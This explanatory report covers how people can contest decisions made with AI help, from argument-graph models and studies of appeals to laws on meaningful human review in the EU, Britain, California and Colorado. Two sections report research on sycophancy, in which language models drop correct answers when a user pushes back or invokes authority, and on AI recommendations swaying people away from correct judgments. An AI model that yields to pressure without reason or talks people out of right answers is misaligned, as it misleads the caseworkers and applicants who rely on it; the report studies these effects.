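The accuracy figures come from models whose arguments no one contested. For negotiation, the main attraction of a graph is that changing an argument can't move a claim's strength in the wrong direction. Freedman and colleagues proved that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument for a claim, or raising that argument's base score, never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same with an argument against it never raises the claim's strength. A user who types an objection into an ordinary chat has no such guarantee. In one of their examples, Mixtral wrongly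 rejected a true claim because of an attacking argument with faulty logic. Lowering that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

However, the guarantee covers only the direction of the change. A user who lowered the score of a sound argument would get a wrong verdict just as reliably. Freedman and colleagues left tests with human users for future work, so their example shows that a correction can work, but not that people usually make good ones.

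Tools for this now exist. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public website where users can inspect and contest a model's graph of arguments. *Glassbox* (Nowak and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who asks a model whether to accept her fourth request this month to review a paper. The first graph rates accepting at 40 per cent. She thinks it underestimates her spare capacity, so she raises the score of the argument about capacity from 0.60 to 0.90 and adds a note. The new score raises the rating to 52 per cent. The model then redraws the graph, drops an objection about other commitments that her note has dealt with, and rates accepting at 63 per cent.

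This is closer to negotiation than changing a number is, because the model revises its arguments in response to her reason. But a user can also easily steer the result. That does little harm when she is deciding how to spend her own time, but a housing applicant should not be able to set the score of her own argument. The office could let the applicant add arguments and evidence and leave the scoring to the caseworker.

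### Models that give way to pressure

In a chat, a language model can respond to anything the user types. This seems like the most natural form of negotiation, but the model may change its answer even when the user has given it no reason to. Researchers call a model's excessive tendency to go along with the user *sycophancy*.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which chat models dropped a correct answer on 10 to 80 per cent of questions when a user asked "Are you sure?" The rate depended on the model and the wording. These experiments were published in 2023 and 2024, so the figures do not describe the newest models. Models usually changed their answers more often when the user suggested a specific wrong answer than when the user expressed doubt, and repeating the challenge over many turns overturned more answers.

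Yielding is sometimes useful, because the model's first answer may be wrong. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models yielded more often when their original answer was wrong, but they also abandoned many correct answers. Letting a model reason before it answered made it somewhat less likely to yield, especially when its answer was correct. An appeal to authority made models more likely to yield, whether they were right or wrong. A caseworker's objection could carry that kind of authority even when he has misread the file.

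Whether a challenge does more good than harm depends on the model's accuracy and on how often it corrects wrong answers and drops right ones when challenged. If the recommendation is right on 90 per cent of files, a routine "Are you sure?" breaks even only when the model corrects its wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it drops its right ones. A caseworker's overrides have to reach the same ratio. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the length of the reply makes a large difference. When models had to answer briefly, those that gave way less also corrected themselves less. When they had room to finish reasoning, the two tendencies were no longer linked, and self-correction became the larger effect.

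Requiring people to give reasons would stop them from pressuring a model without any, but bad reasons can also mislead a model. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a wrong answer to each exercise, presented it as the user's opinion, and varied the justification. The most damaging justifications were plausible mistakes that another model had made on the same exercise. Every model configuration tested did worse when given misleading suggestions.

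Training models to resist objections has a drawback too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) presents evidence that yielding to a user is one case of a more general process in which models revise their answers in response to new information. If so, a crude remedy for sycophancy could also make a model less responsive to the wage slips. The office could test for both problems by giving the model the same files three times, once with a bare objection, once with a plausible but irrelevant argument and once with real new evidence. A model suited to negotiation would change its recommendation mainly in the third case.

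An argument graph helps against a bare objection such as "Are you sure?", which adds no argument and so cannot change the calculation. It protects less against a plausible but mistaken argument if the same language model decides how convincing each argument is.

### Models that talk people out of a correct judgment

A model can also put pressure on a person. In the heart-sound trial, doctors and students gave up correct answers after seeing a wrong one from the AI system, although the system gave no argument for it. Arguments may add to the effect. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who saw the model's recommendation with an explanation were no more accurate than people who worked alone, but they were more confident in their decisions, averaging 6.0 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

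The participants who deliberated had a low rate of switching, which shows that they resisted better. But they were arguing with GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, about recommendations that were wrong half the time, and many of them noticed the flaws. A more fluent system could make a wrong recommendation harder to resist, and the study did not test how people would cope with such a system.

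People may decide better if they hear arguments for both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examines two ways to help a judge choose between opposing statements. In a consultancy, an AI consultant spends three rounds trying to persuade the judge of one assigned statement, and the judge can ask questions. In a debate, the judge hears arguments for both statements. People corrected their judgments through debate, while weaker AI models did not. A caseworker's discussion of a refusal with the model that recommended it resembles a consultancy. The office could make it more like a debate by also showing him the best case for granting the application. Freedman and colleagues' graphs present both sides automatically, because the language model has to look for arguments for and against.

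The difference between people and weaker models also counts against using a cheap second model to referee the exchange in place of the caseworker.

### Whether a machine can answer "why"

Sarra doubts that an automated procedure could properly handle a dispute about its own decisions, and this objection might apply even to a model that yielded only to good arguments. Sarra argues that contesting a decision is an act of defence, in which the person gives reasons specific to her situation, the other side answers them, and someone impartial judges. A statistical calculation based on other people's cases is poorly suited to a dispute about what makes her case different.

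The second part of the objection is about explanation. A complete description of a neural network, including every weight, shows *how* it arrived at a refusal. An applicant who contests the refusal wants to know *why* it is justified, and Sarra holds that the machine does not distinguish the two. In the housing office, the "how" might be that a high income figure pushed the score over a threshold. The "why" would be that the benefit is for people who cannot afford their rent, and last year's income is usually good evidence of what someone can afford. The warehouse worker has a strong reply to this justification but almost no reply to an account of how the score was produced.

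Handling disputes automatically also leads to a regress. If a second program judged someone's objection, its ruling would be another automated decision, which they could contest too. On Sarra's reading of the rules, they could end the sequence only by asking for a human.

Leofante and colleagues are much more optimistic about what machines can do in a dispute, though they do not discuss Sarra's paper. They think a contestable system needs to explain its decision, interact with the person contesting it, assess the grounds she offers, and revise its decision-making if she is right. They call this revision *redress*. In the loan example, it could mean adding a parental leave exception to the first rule. They argue that computational argumentation can support all of these steps, because the same graph can hold the explanation, her reply and the correction. They offer this as a research programme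 and say that combining the existing pieces into a complete system will take considerable engineering work.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a system that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The system uses general argument graphs for the possible treatments and applies the same graphs to each patient. A doctor can contest the recommendation for one patient, or change a shared graph so that the correction also applies to later patients.

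These systems answer part of Sarra's objection. They give an applicant more than a list of weights. "The tax record is out of date" is a reason she can understand and dispute, and disputing it changes the recommendation through a calculation that anyone can check. But if Sarra asks why her wage slips scored 0.7 and not 0.3, the only answer may be that a language model produced that number, which is again a "how", whereas a caseworker who set the score himself could defend it.

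Sarra points out that people who ask for reasons can also question the assumptions behind the whole arrangement, including the choice to automate. The applicant might ask why the office relies on last year's tax records when so many of its tenants work irregular hours. Someone could add that argument to a graph, but only the people who chose the system can answer for that choice.

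## What the person affected by a decision can do

The warehouse worker cannot override the model's recommendation, but she can contest the refusal. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes an idealised version of this process in six steps. The person learns of the decision, may ask for an explanation, considers whether a challenge is worth making, and argues for a different outcome. The system may reply with a justification, and then someone settles the argument. Diakopoulos stresses that the process depends on power, and an applicant may be entitled to an answer and still not get one.

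### Finding out that there is something to contest

In 2019, the Australian government asked for comments on draft ethical principles for AI, including one that people should be able to challenge an algorithm that affects them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses the 65 published responses, out of 116, that mentioned appeals, remedies or related terms.

Most of these respondents wanted the procedures that already exist for human decisions. They pointed out that a person must first know that a decision exists and that she can contest it. She then needs enough explanation to decide whether to contest it, and a clear way to request a review. No response described in detail how that would work. Most responses came from universities and companies, so they reflect what organisations expect of an appeal process more than what applicants need.

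In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) showed 17 Amsterdam civil servants a two-minute video about an imagined car that photographs rubbish in the streets. In the video, residents ask how the car works, raise a concern, discuss it with a city representative, and agree with the city on what to do about it. The civil servants, who would have to run such a system, then described what would make this difficult in practice.

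People may not know that an algorithm was used in a decision about them. Others misunderstand what a system does. Some residents wrongly believed that the city's parking-enforcement cars recorded images of people in the street. The civil servants therefore opposed a separate contact point for "digital matters" and preferred a single telephone number, with staff working out which complaints concern an algorithm. The warehouse worker could then report that her income had fallen, even if she did not know that a model had used the old figure.

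### Disputes over facts and disputes over norms

Diakopoulos uses a loan application to distinguish explanation from justification. A bank's AI system rejects an applicant. The explanation is that her debts are too high for her income. The justification is that lending to her would break the bank's responsible-lending policy, which protects customers from debt they cannot afford.

A loan applicant can dispute the facts by showing that the bank has the wrong figure for her debts or income. She can also accept the figures and dispute the norm, for example by arguing that a principle of fair lending should outweigh the bank's policy. A clerk with a recent bank statement can settle a dispute over the figures, but a dispute over the policy needs someone who knows the reasons behind it and has the authority to depart from it.

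The warehouse worker could face either kind of dispute, depending on the wording of the benefit rules. If the limit applies to current income, the office has used an outdated figure, and her wage slips prove it. If it applies to income in the last tax year, the figure is correct, and she would have to argue that the rules should make an exception for people whose income has since fallen sharply. She cannot tell which argument she needs from a letter that gives only "income above the limit" as the reason.

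In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term visitors what they would want from a letter accusing them of renting illegally. A third of them knew little about AI and a third knew a great deal. In the interviews, each person read an invented letter in which their own city made this accusation and warned of a penalty of up to €21,750. They then read an information sheet about the AI system that had helped to flag them, based on one that Amsterdam had designed but not yet put into use. The sheet listed how much each factor had raised the risk score, such as 3.87 for the street code.

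All 21 participants first wanted to know why the city had flagged them, which they could not learn from the list of factors. One asked what rule they had broken and added, "Don't give me these numbers." Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the model worked, because they did not see how to use that information in an objection. Those with experience of AI fairness wanted to know about the model and how it was developed so they could question the choices behind it.

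Some participants would have challenged the system itself, only if it had flagged them when they had not rented out their home at all. Proving that they had not rented it out would be hard, so their best defence might be to challenge the method that produced the accusation.

All of these participants had a university degree, so they were better prepared than many applicants would be. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, and some noticed problems with the system only because they had read it. An office that publishes such a sheet should not assume that people who raise no objection have read it and found nothing wrong.

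### From a correction to an appeal

Once the warehouse worker knows the reason for the refusal, she has several ways to respond.

| What she does | What she sends | What the office or another body must do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the data | Her new wage slips | Update the income figure and run the model again |
| States her view | An account of how her employer cut her hours | Read it and take it into account |
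| Asks the caseworker for a change | A request to replace "refuse" with "grant" | Decide on the request and give reasons |
| Asks for an internal review | An objection to the refusal | Have an official at the office reconsider the decision |
| Asks for an external review | A complaint or appeal | Have an ombudsman, regulator or court examine the decision |

Computer scientists also study "recourse", which they define narrowly as showing a person which changes to her data would produce a different output. As Lyons and colleagues explain, this approach assumes that the decision was correct. It could help a loan applicant by telling her to pay off a credit card. But it wouldn't help the warehouse worker, because it would tell her to earn less when she already earns less than the decision assumed.

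Amsterdam's parking fines combine several of these steps. Cameras on a car read number plates, and software checks them against a parking register. If the driver has not paid within five minutes, an inspector looks at four photographs to check the plate and see whether, for instance, the driver was unloading. In doubtful cases, a colleague goes to the spot by scooter. A driver who receives a fine has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs, and a separate service will object on the driver's behalf for free.

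Drivers can check these photographs without knowing how the software recognises number plates. The housing office could similarly show the warehouse worker the income figure it used and the date of the record it came from.

The Australian respondents disagreed about who should carry out a review. Some insisted on a human reviewer, even when a person had made the original decision with help from AI. National Australia Bank warned that people could introduce bias and that another reviewer might not reach the same result. The bail study in the large American city supports this worry, since most judges there did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But a reviewer who hears an appeal has an advantage, because the applicant has said where to look for the mistake.

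Most people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed also preferred a human reviewer. They thought a person could handle unclear cases and change the result. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because they expected to know much less than the official.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on appeals against social media moderation decisions. Compared with offering no appeal, none of the appeal designs tested made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. Supporters of contestability often expect people to see a decision as more legitimate if they can challenge it, but these results did not support that expectation.

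Participants' written appeals suggest a possible reason. People challenged the decision itself but also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation, and the system's inconsistency. Reversing a single decision would not address those objections.

In an online experiment on loan decisions, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested explanations, human oversight and appeals together, with more encouraging results (*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*). Explanations and appeals improved people's views of how fair the information and the procedure were, according to the summary in Yurrita Semperena (2025), *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved these views.

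The two experiments may not conflict, because a loan differs from a deleted post and the researchers measured different aspects of fairness. In a later study that combined interviews with a large survey experiment, Yurrita Semperena did find that human intervention made decisions seem fairer. The decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data also affected people's views. An office that announces "a person checks every decision" may therefore get different reactions depending on who that person is and what the model does.

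All of these measure how fair a process seems, so a clear letter and a sympathetic reviewer could improve them without correcting any wrong refusals.

### How organisations respond to a challenge

Real appeals often work less well than the ones in these experiments. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users about moderation systems that combined human and automated review. Of these users, 230 had appealed a decision. Many had trouble doing so, often because the platform gave no instructions, and some complained that they never received an answer. Some platforms offered no appeal at all.

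In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined what organisations do when someone challenges their AI systems. They collected 87 candidate disputes from an incident database, earlier research and news reports, and kept 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. They then traced each dispute through court papers, official statements and press coverage. The organisations' responses fell into six groups.

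| Response | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that a chatbot that had misled a customer was a separate legal entity | The customer received compensation |
| Denying or playing down harm | A vice-president of NEDA, an American eating-disorder charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | The charity shut the chatbot down |
| Restricting challenges | Arkansas argued that people whose home care it had cut must exhaust its own procedures before going to court | The state's supreme court rejected the argument |
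| Defending the algorithm | Britain's prime minister called an algorithm for grading school exams "robust" | The government withdrew it the same year |
| Withholding information | Teachers in Houston could not examine the proprietary model that assessed them | They argued that this denied them due process and won a favourable settlement |
| Conceding slowly | Idaho settled a case over the formula behind its Medicaid care budgets in 2017 | It had still not fully carried out the settlement by 2026 |

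The challengers in these examples got at least part of what they wanted, but the examples don't represent all disputes. Pi and colleagues could study only cases that had become public, and people who gave up after an unanswered letter rarely make the news. Some well-supported challenges failed. For instance, several European authorities fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

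Denial and delay can help an organisation even when its arguments eventually fail, because the challenger has to spend time and money answering them. The Idaho dispute has lasted fourteen years. When the state claimed that its formula was a trade secret, the plaintiffs stopped attacking the formula directly and argued that the state had given people no meaningful chance to contest cuts to their care. This argument made the settlement possible.

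Four of the disputes, including the one over British exam grades, ended within a year. In each, the harm was immediate, it was clear who had caused it, and the organisation could easily replace the system. A housing office could also do this, by having its caseworkers go back to deciding applications without the model.

An organisation can also compensate the person who complains and leave the system unchanged. Arkansas paid some people for the care they had lost, but resisted an audit of its algorithm. The housing office could likewise grant the warehouse worker's appeal and go on refusing everyone else whose hours had fallen.

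### What a reversal rate does not show

An office can reverse most of the refusals that people appeal against even if most of its refusals are right, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone with wage slips that prove the office wrong has more reason to appeal than someone who knows that she earns too much to qualify. This pushes the reversal rate above the error rate. But many people with a good case never appeal, so the figures don't include the wrong refusals they received.

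The following two invented offices would publish identical appeal statistics. Their reviewers always reach the right answer.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 400 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 5 | 5 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all refusals that are wrong | 10% | 40% |

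In both offices, 2.5 per cent of refused applicants appeal, and four in five of those who appeal win. The second office makes four times as many mistakes, but its applicants are less likely to challenge them.

Let *t* be the share of refusals that people appeal against and *v* the share of those appeals that succeed. If the reviewers are always right, the share of all refusals that are wrong must lie between

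*t* × *v* and *t* × *v* + (1 − *t*).

Based on the published figures, the error rate for these offices could be anywhere from 2 to 99.5 per cent. The lower figure assumes that every refusal without an appeal was correct, and the higher figure assumes that all of them were wrong.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and some reversals do not correct a mistake. If the warehouse worker sends her wage slips only when she appeals, the original refusal may have been reasonable given the evidence the office had. Appeals will not reveal benefits that were wrongly granted, because nobody appeals against a benefit they wanted.

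It is also hard to tell from a reversal whether the AI or a person was at fault. In a class action against the American health insurer UnitedHealth, patients allege that the company used a flawed algorithm to deny coverage. According to Pi and colleagues, UnitedHealth replied that the tool only advises the people who make the decisions, and it tried to limit what the plaintiffs could learn about the algorithm. If a patient wins an appeal against such a denial, the insurer's employee may have followed a bad recommendation, ignored a good one, or applied a coverage rule unrelated to the tool. To tell which happened, the insurer would have to record the tool's recommendation as well as the final decision.

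An office can estimate its error rate by having someone review a random sample of refusals, whether or not the applicants appealed. In a sample of 200, the reviewer would expect to find about 20 wrong refusals in the first office and about 80 in the second.

### Who has to do the work

The most common criticism of relying on appeals is that they leave the victims of a mistake to correct it. A forum convened by the consultancy KPMG told the Australian government that the burden "shouldn't rest solely with victims". The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time they would lose to an unjustified accusation.

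The burden also falls unequally. *The Right to Contestation* (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, 2024) discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare payments with tax records and sent people debt notices, and which ran without human oversight from 2016. It often used average income instead of what a person had earned in the period concerned, so many people received demands for money they did not owe. The warehouse worker's refusal involves a similar error. Collins and colleagues point out that Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit system hit people on low incomes hardest, who are less likely to challenge a government decision or be able to afford a lawyer.

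The Amsterdam civil servants called a related problem "reporting inequality". Residents of wealthier neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish, so the city serves them better. If the city changed an algorithm whenever someone complained, it could give the same people more influence. Some civil servants replied that a complaint from one resident can justify a change that benefits most of the others. They agreed that officials need to judge complaints on their merits instead of their number.

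One remedy is to give people someone to act for them. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes interviews with 44 people involved in housing assistance in the north-eastern United States and rural South India. The researchers chose settings without algorithms to learn how people already deal with a refusal. Intermediaries and communities did much of the work that made a challenge possible, and they began well before the refusal. A tenants' adviser who helps the warehouse worker with her original application might notice the outdated tax record before the model uses it.

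Advisers need information about the system too. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) presents an interface, designed with social counsellors, for explaining and contesting decisions in welfare fraud detection. A counsellor who sees many clients can learn to use such a tool, while an applicant may need it only once.

People can also challenge a system together. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that individual complaints may not fix a systemic harm unless someone combines them. A tenant who is wrongly refused sees only their own case, but a tenants' union with 50 similar letters can show that the model fails whenever someone's hours change during the year. Several people whom Yurrita and colleagues interviewed said they would challenge the system itself only as part of a group. Lawyers brought a class action over Robodebt in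 2019, and the government announced that repayments would begin in 2020.

Collective challenges also have limits. The people affected have to find one another, which is hard when each receives a private letter. Pi and colleagues found that coalitions and publicity helped, but could not make up for a missing legal remedy or persuade an organisation whose core interests were at stake. The Amsterdam civil servants said that their city's participation schemes had no way for one resident to represent a group, and that participants were often the "usual suspects".

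The office can take over part of the burden by checking refusals before anyone complains. One interviewee wanted officials to contest the AI's output themselves before they sent a letter. Another proposed that the city first contact the person, give its reasons and discuss whether the system had made a mistake. Amsterdam's parking inspectors already do some of this by looking at the photographs before the city issues a fine.

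A ten-minute call before each of 1,000 refusals would take the housing office about 167 hours of staff time. The office could reduce this by calling only applicants with old income records, such as the warehouse worker, and reviewing a random sample of the rest. The worker would still need a right of appeal if the caseworker agreed that her wages had fallen but said the rules count only last year's income.

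## What the law requires of human review

The warehouse worker's right to have a person review her refusal may depend on how carefully the caseworker checked it the first time. Several laws give people extra rights when a computer makes a decision about them, but not when an official makes it with a computer's help. Regulators and courts therefore have to determine whether the official made the decision or only signed off on the computer's.

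The wording of these laws varies widely. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of American bills, lists requirements for "significant oversight", "affirmative review" and "intervention". It is often unclear whether a person must make the decision or only hear an appeal. Still, most of the rules require, in effect, that the person have enough information, time, competence and authority to decide differently. In the housing office, the caseworker would have to see the wage slips as well as the tax record, have time to read them, know the benefit rules, and be free to sign "grant".

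### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A public office would normally rely on a law instead, and that law must contain its own suitable safeguards.

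European regulators have tried to stop organisations from using the word "solely" to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes their guidelines, under which an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". The guidelines also say that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

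In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way to avoid the rules on automated decisions, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit-information company. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it described its method in general terms but treated the weights as a trade secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in her legal protection, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

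Under the ruling, if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, the score may count as the decision even though a bank employee formally made it. The same could apply to the housing office if it bought its recommendations from an outside firm and its caseworkers almost always followed them.

### The Uber case

*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) describes the Dutch data protection authority's decision to fine Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. It temporarily blocked some accounts for suspected fraud and permanently deactivated some drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that Article 22 prohibits and had failed to tell drivers about them. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers.

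Uber is appealing. The company says that its staff now take part in such decisions and that drivers can contest the loss of an account. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped, so the dispute is about past practice. In an earlier case, in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the deactivation of several drivers whom Uber accused of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

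Hennis suggests checking whether a reviewer can reach a different outcome, sees why the system flagged this particular person, and has the time, training and standing to disagree. The organisation that makes the decision has to provide the reviewer, even if a software supplier provides documents about its tool.

### Britain's new safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The old article prohibited solely automated decisions with serious effects, apart from the three exceptions. The new rules allow most of them, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records, but Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Computer Weekly reports that Silkie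 Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had helped to "decimate" protection against automated decisions.

The safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and organisations can misjudge this. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

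Recruitment software often ranks applicants, and a recruiter then reads only the highest-scoring applications. The ICO explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that this is not enough, because human involvement must cover every candidate. Even if the recruiter considers the top 20 applications carefully, the software has rejected everyone else. Human involvement in designing the scoring model is not enough either.

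Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), calling for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. It also criticised large technology companies for passing liability to organisations that use their systems but are often less able to identify the risks. The committee's recommendations to the government have no legal force.

The committee wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. It wanted reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form their own view rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Tom Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, discusses this passage in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) on his blog, Digital Society & Policy, and adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act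 on their judgment in the time available.

### The EU's AI Act

The GDPR's test is whether a person took part in a decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them properly. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

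Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system has serious effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She has this right even if an official reviewed her case carefully, because the article does not require the decision to be solely automated.

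The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. EU lawmakers have since postponed the rules on high-risk systems, and *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) gives December 2027 as the deadline for most companies to comply with the oversight rules. The delay's effect on Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the chapter that contains Article 14, but it covers only systems that this chapter classes as high-risk. An applicant may therefore struggle to use it before the other high-risk rules apply.

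### California: corroborating the output

California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate its output before the employer acts. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading (SmarterArticles, *No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026). The employer must then notify the worker that it relied primarily on a system, and the worker can ask for a description of the data the system used. Penalties are up to $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under the Act.

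An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation", according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The version that passed is weaker. CDF Labor Law (2026), an employment law firm, explains that the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the data that produced the output "or other relevant supporting information".

This could make the check almost worthless. Suppose a warehouse's system recommends dismissing a worker because his scanner was idle for two hours. A manager checks the scanner log, sees the idle time and confirms the recommendation. If the worker spent those hours helping an injured colleague, the log would not show it. A housing caseworker who checked a refusal against the same outdated tax record would be equally unlikely to find the mistake. SB 947 would not cover the caseworker's decision, though, because it concerns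 only employment.

### Colorado: presuming that the output mattered

Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers a wider range of decisions, including those on loans, jobs and public benefits. The May 2026 version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains an unusually detailed definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must:

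- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the review;
- not "default to the system output";
- have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind the output.

A person can request such a review after an unfavourable decision that the system "materially influenced", but the organisation has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law covers housing benefit in principle, but it places these duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a city office.

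The state's lawyers then had to decide when an output counts as influencing a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two options in August. One would exclude only outputs that were a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" factor in the decision. The other would also have excluded outputs that were not a substantial factor. Both presumed that an output had influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it and the decision agreed with it.

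The attorney general adopted rules in November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes their presumption that a score or recommendation influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager interviews candidates, reads their work samples and also looks at their AI scores. This manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the review, but one who simply hires the top name on the list cannot.

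The organisation can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. Evidence that the decision-maker has made a decision that differs from the output also counts. If the law applies, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role in an unfavourable decision. It must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review.

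Businesses object to how much the law covers. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, points out that California's separate privacy rules apply only to systems that "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. It wants Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a person keeps full authority over the decision. That presumption would remove much of the law's effect, since a person can have full authority and still approve every recommendation without reading it.

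The presumption may not be tested for some time. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The attorney general's office also plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding.

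### Which designs would count in the housing office

No single law covers every design the housing office might use, but the shared conditions give a fairly clear answer for most of them.

| Design | Meaningful human involvement in a refusal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker sees "refuse" and the tax record, and confirms with one click | Probably not | He has no evidence that could lead him to a different decision |
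| He sees "refuse" with the whole file and can sign either decision | Probably, if he has time to read the file and does so | He can find the mistake and correct it |
| He records his own decision before the recommendation appears | Probably, on the same conditions | The record also helps to show that he decided independently |
| The model decides confident cases and defers the rest | Not in the refusals it decides itself | Nobody looks at those files |
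| The model grants benefits itself and sends every "refuse" to him with the whole file | Probably, on the same conditions | He considers every refusal |
| The model decides everything, and he looks only at appeals | No | His review comes after the decision |

Under the deferral design, a model that refused the warehouse worker with 97 per cent confidence would decide her case alone. The caseworker's careful review of uncertain files would not help her, just as a recruiter's attention to top candidates does not help the rejected ones.

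Time could be a problem even in the better designs. An office could not honestly claim to give its caseworkers enough time if it sent them more refusals than they could read properly.

Evidence of independence can also mislead. People who record their own answer first may still abandon it when they see the AI's, as happened in the heart-sound trial. An office may cite its many overrides, but these may show only that its caseworkers often disagree with the model, rightly or wrongly.

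None of these laws requires the office to show that its reviewers improve decisions. They mostly regulate the conditions of the review, which are easier to check. Most of the bail judges in the large American city had the authority and information to override the algorithm, but their overrides made the results worse.

### Losing rights because a person was involved

Under Article 22 and its British replacement, the warehouse worker has special rights only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision to refuse her claim. If the caseworker reads her whole file but overlooks the wage slips, the refusal is still wrong, but the office doesn't have to offer her the safeguards for automated decisions. She may still be able to appeal under the benefit rules, but a rejected job applicant or borrower may have no similar right.

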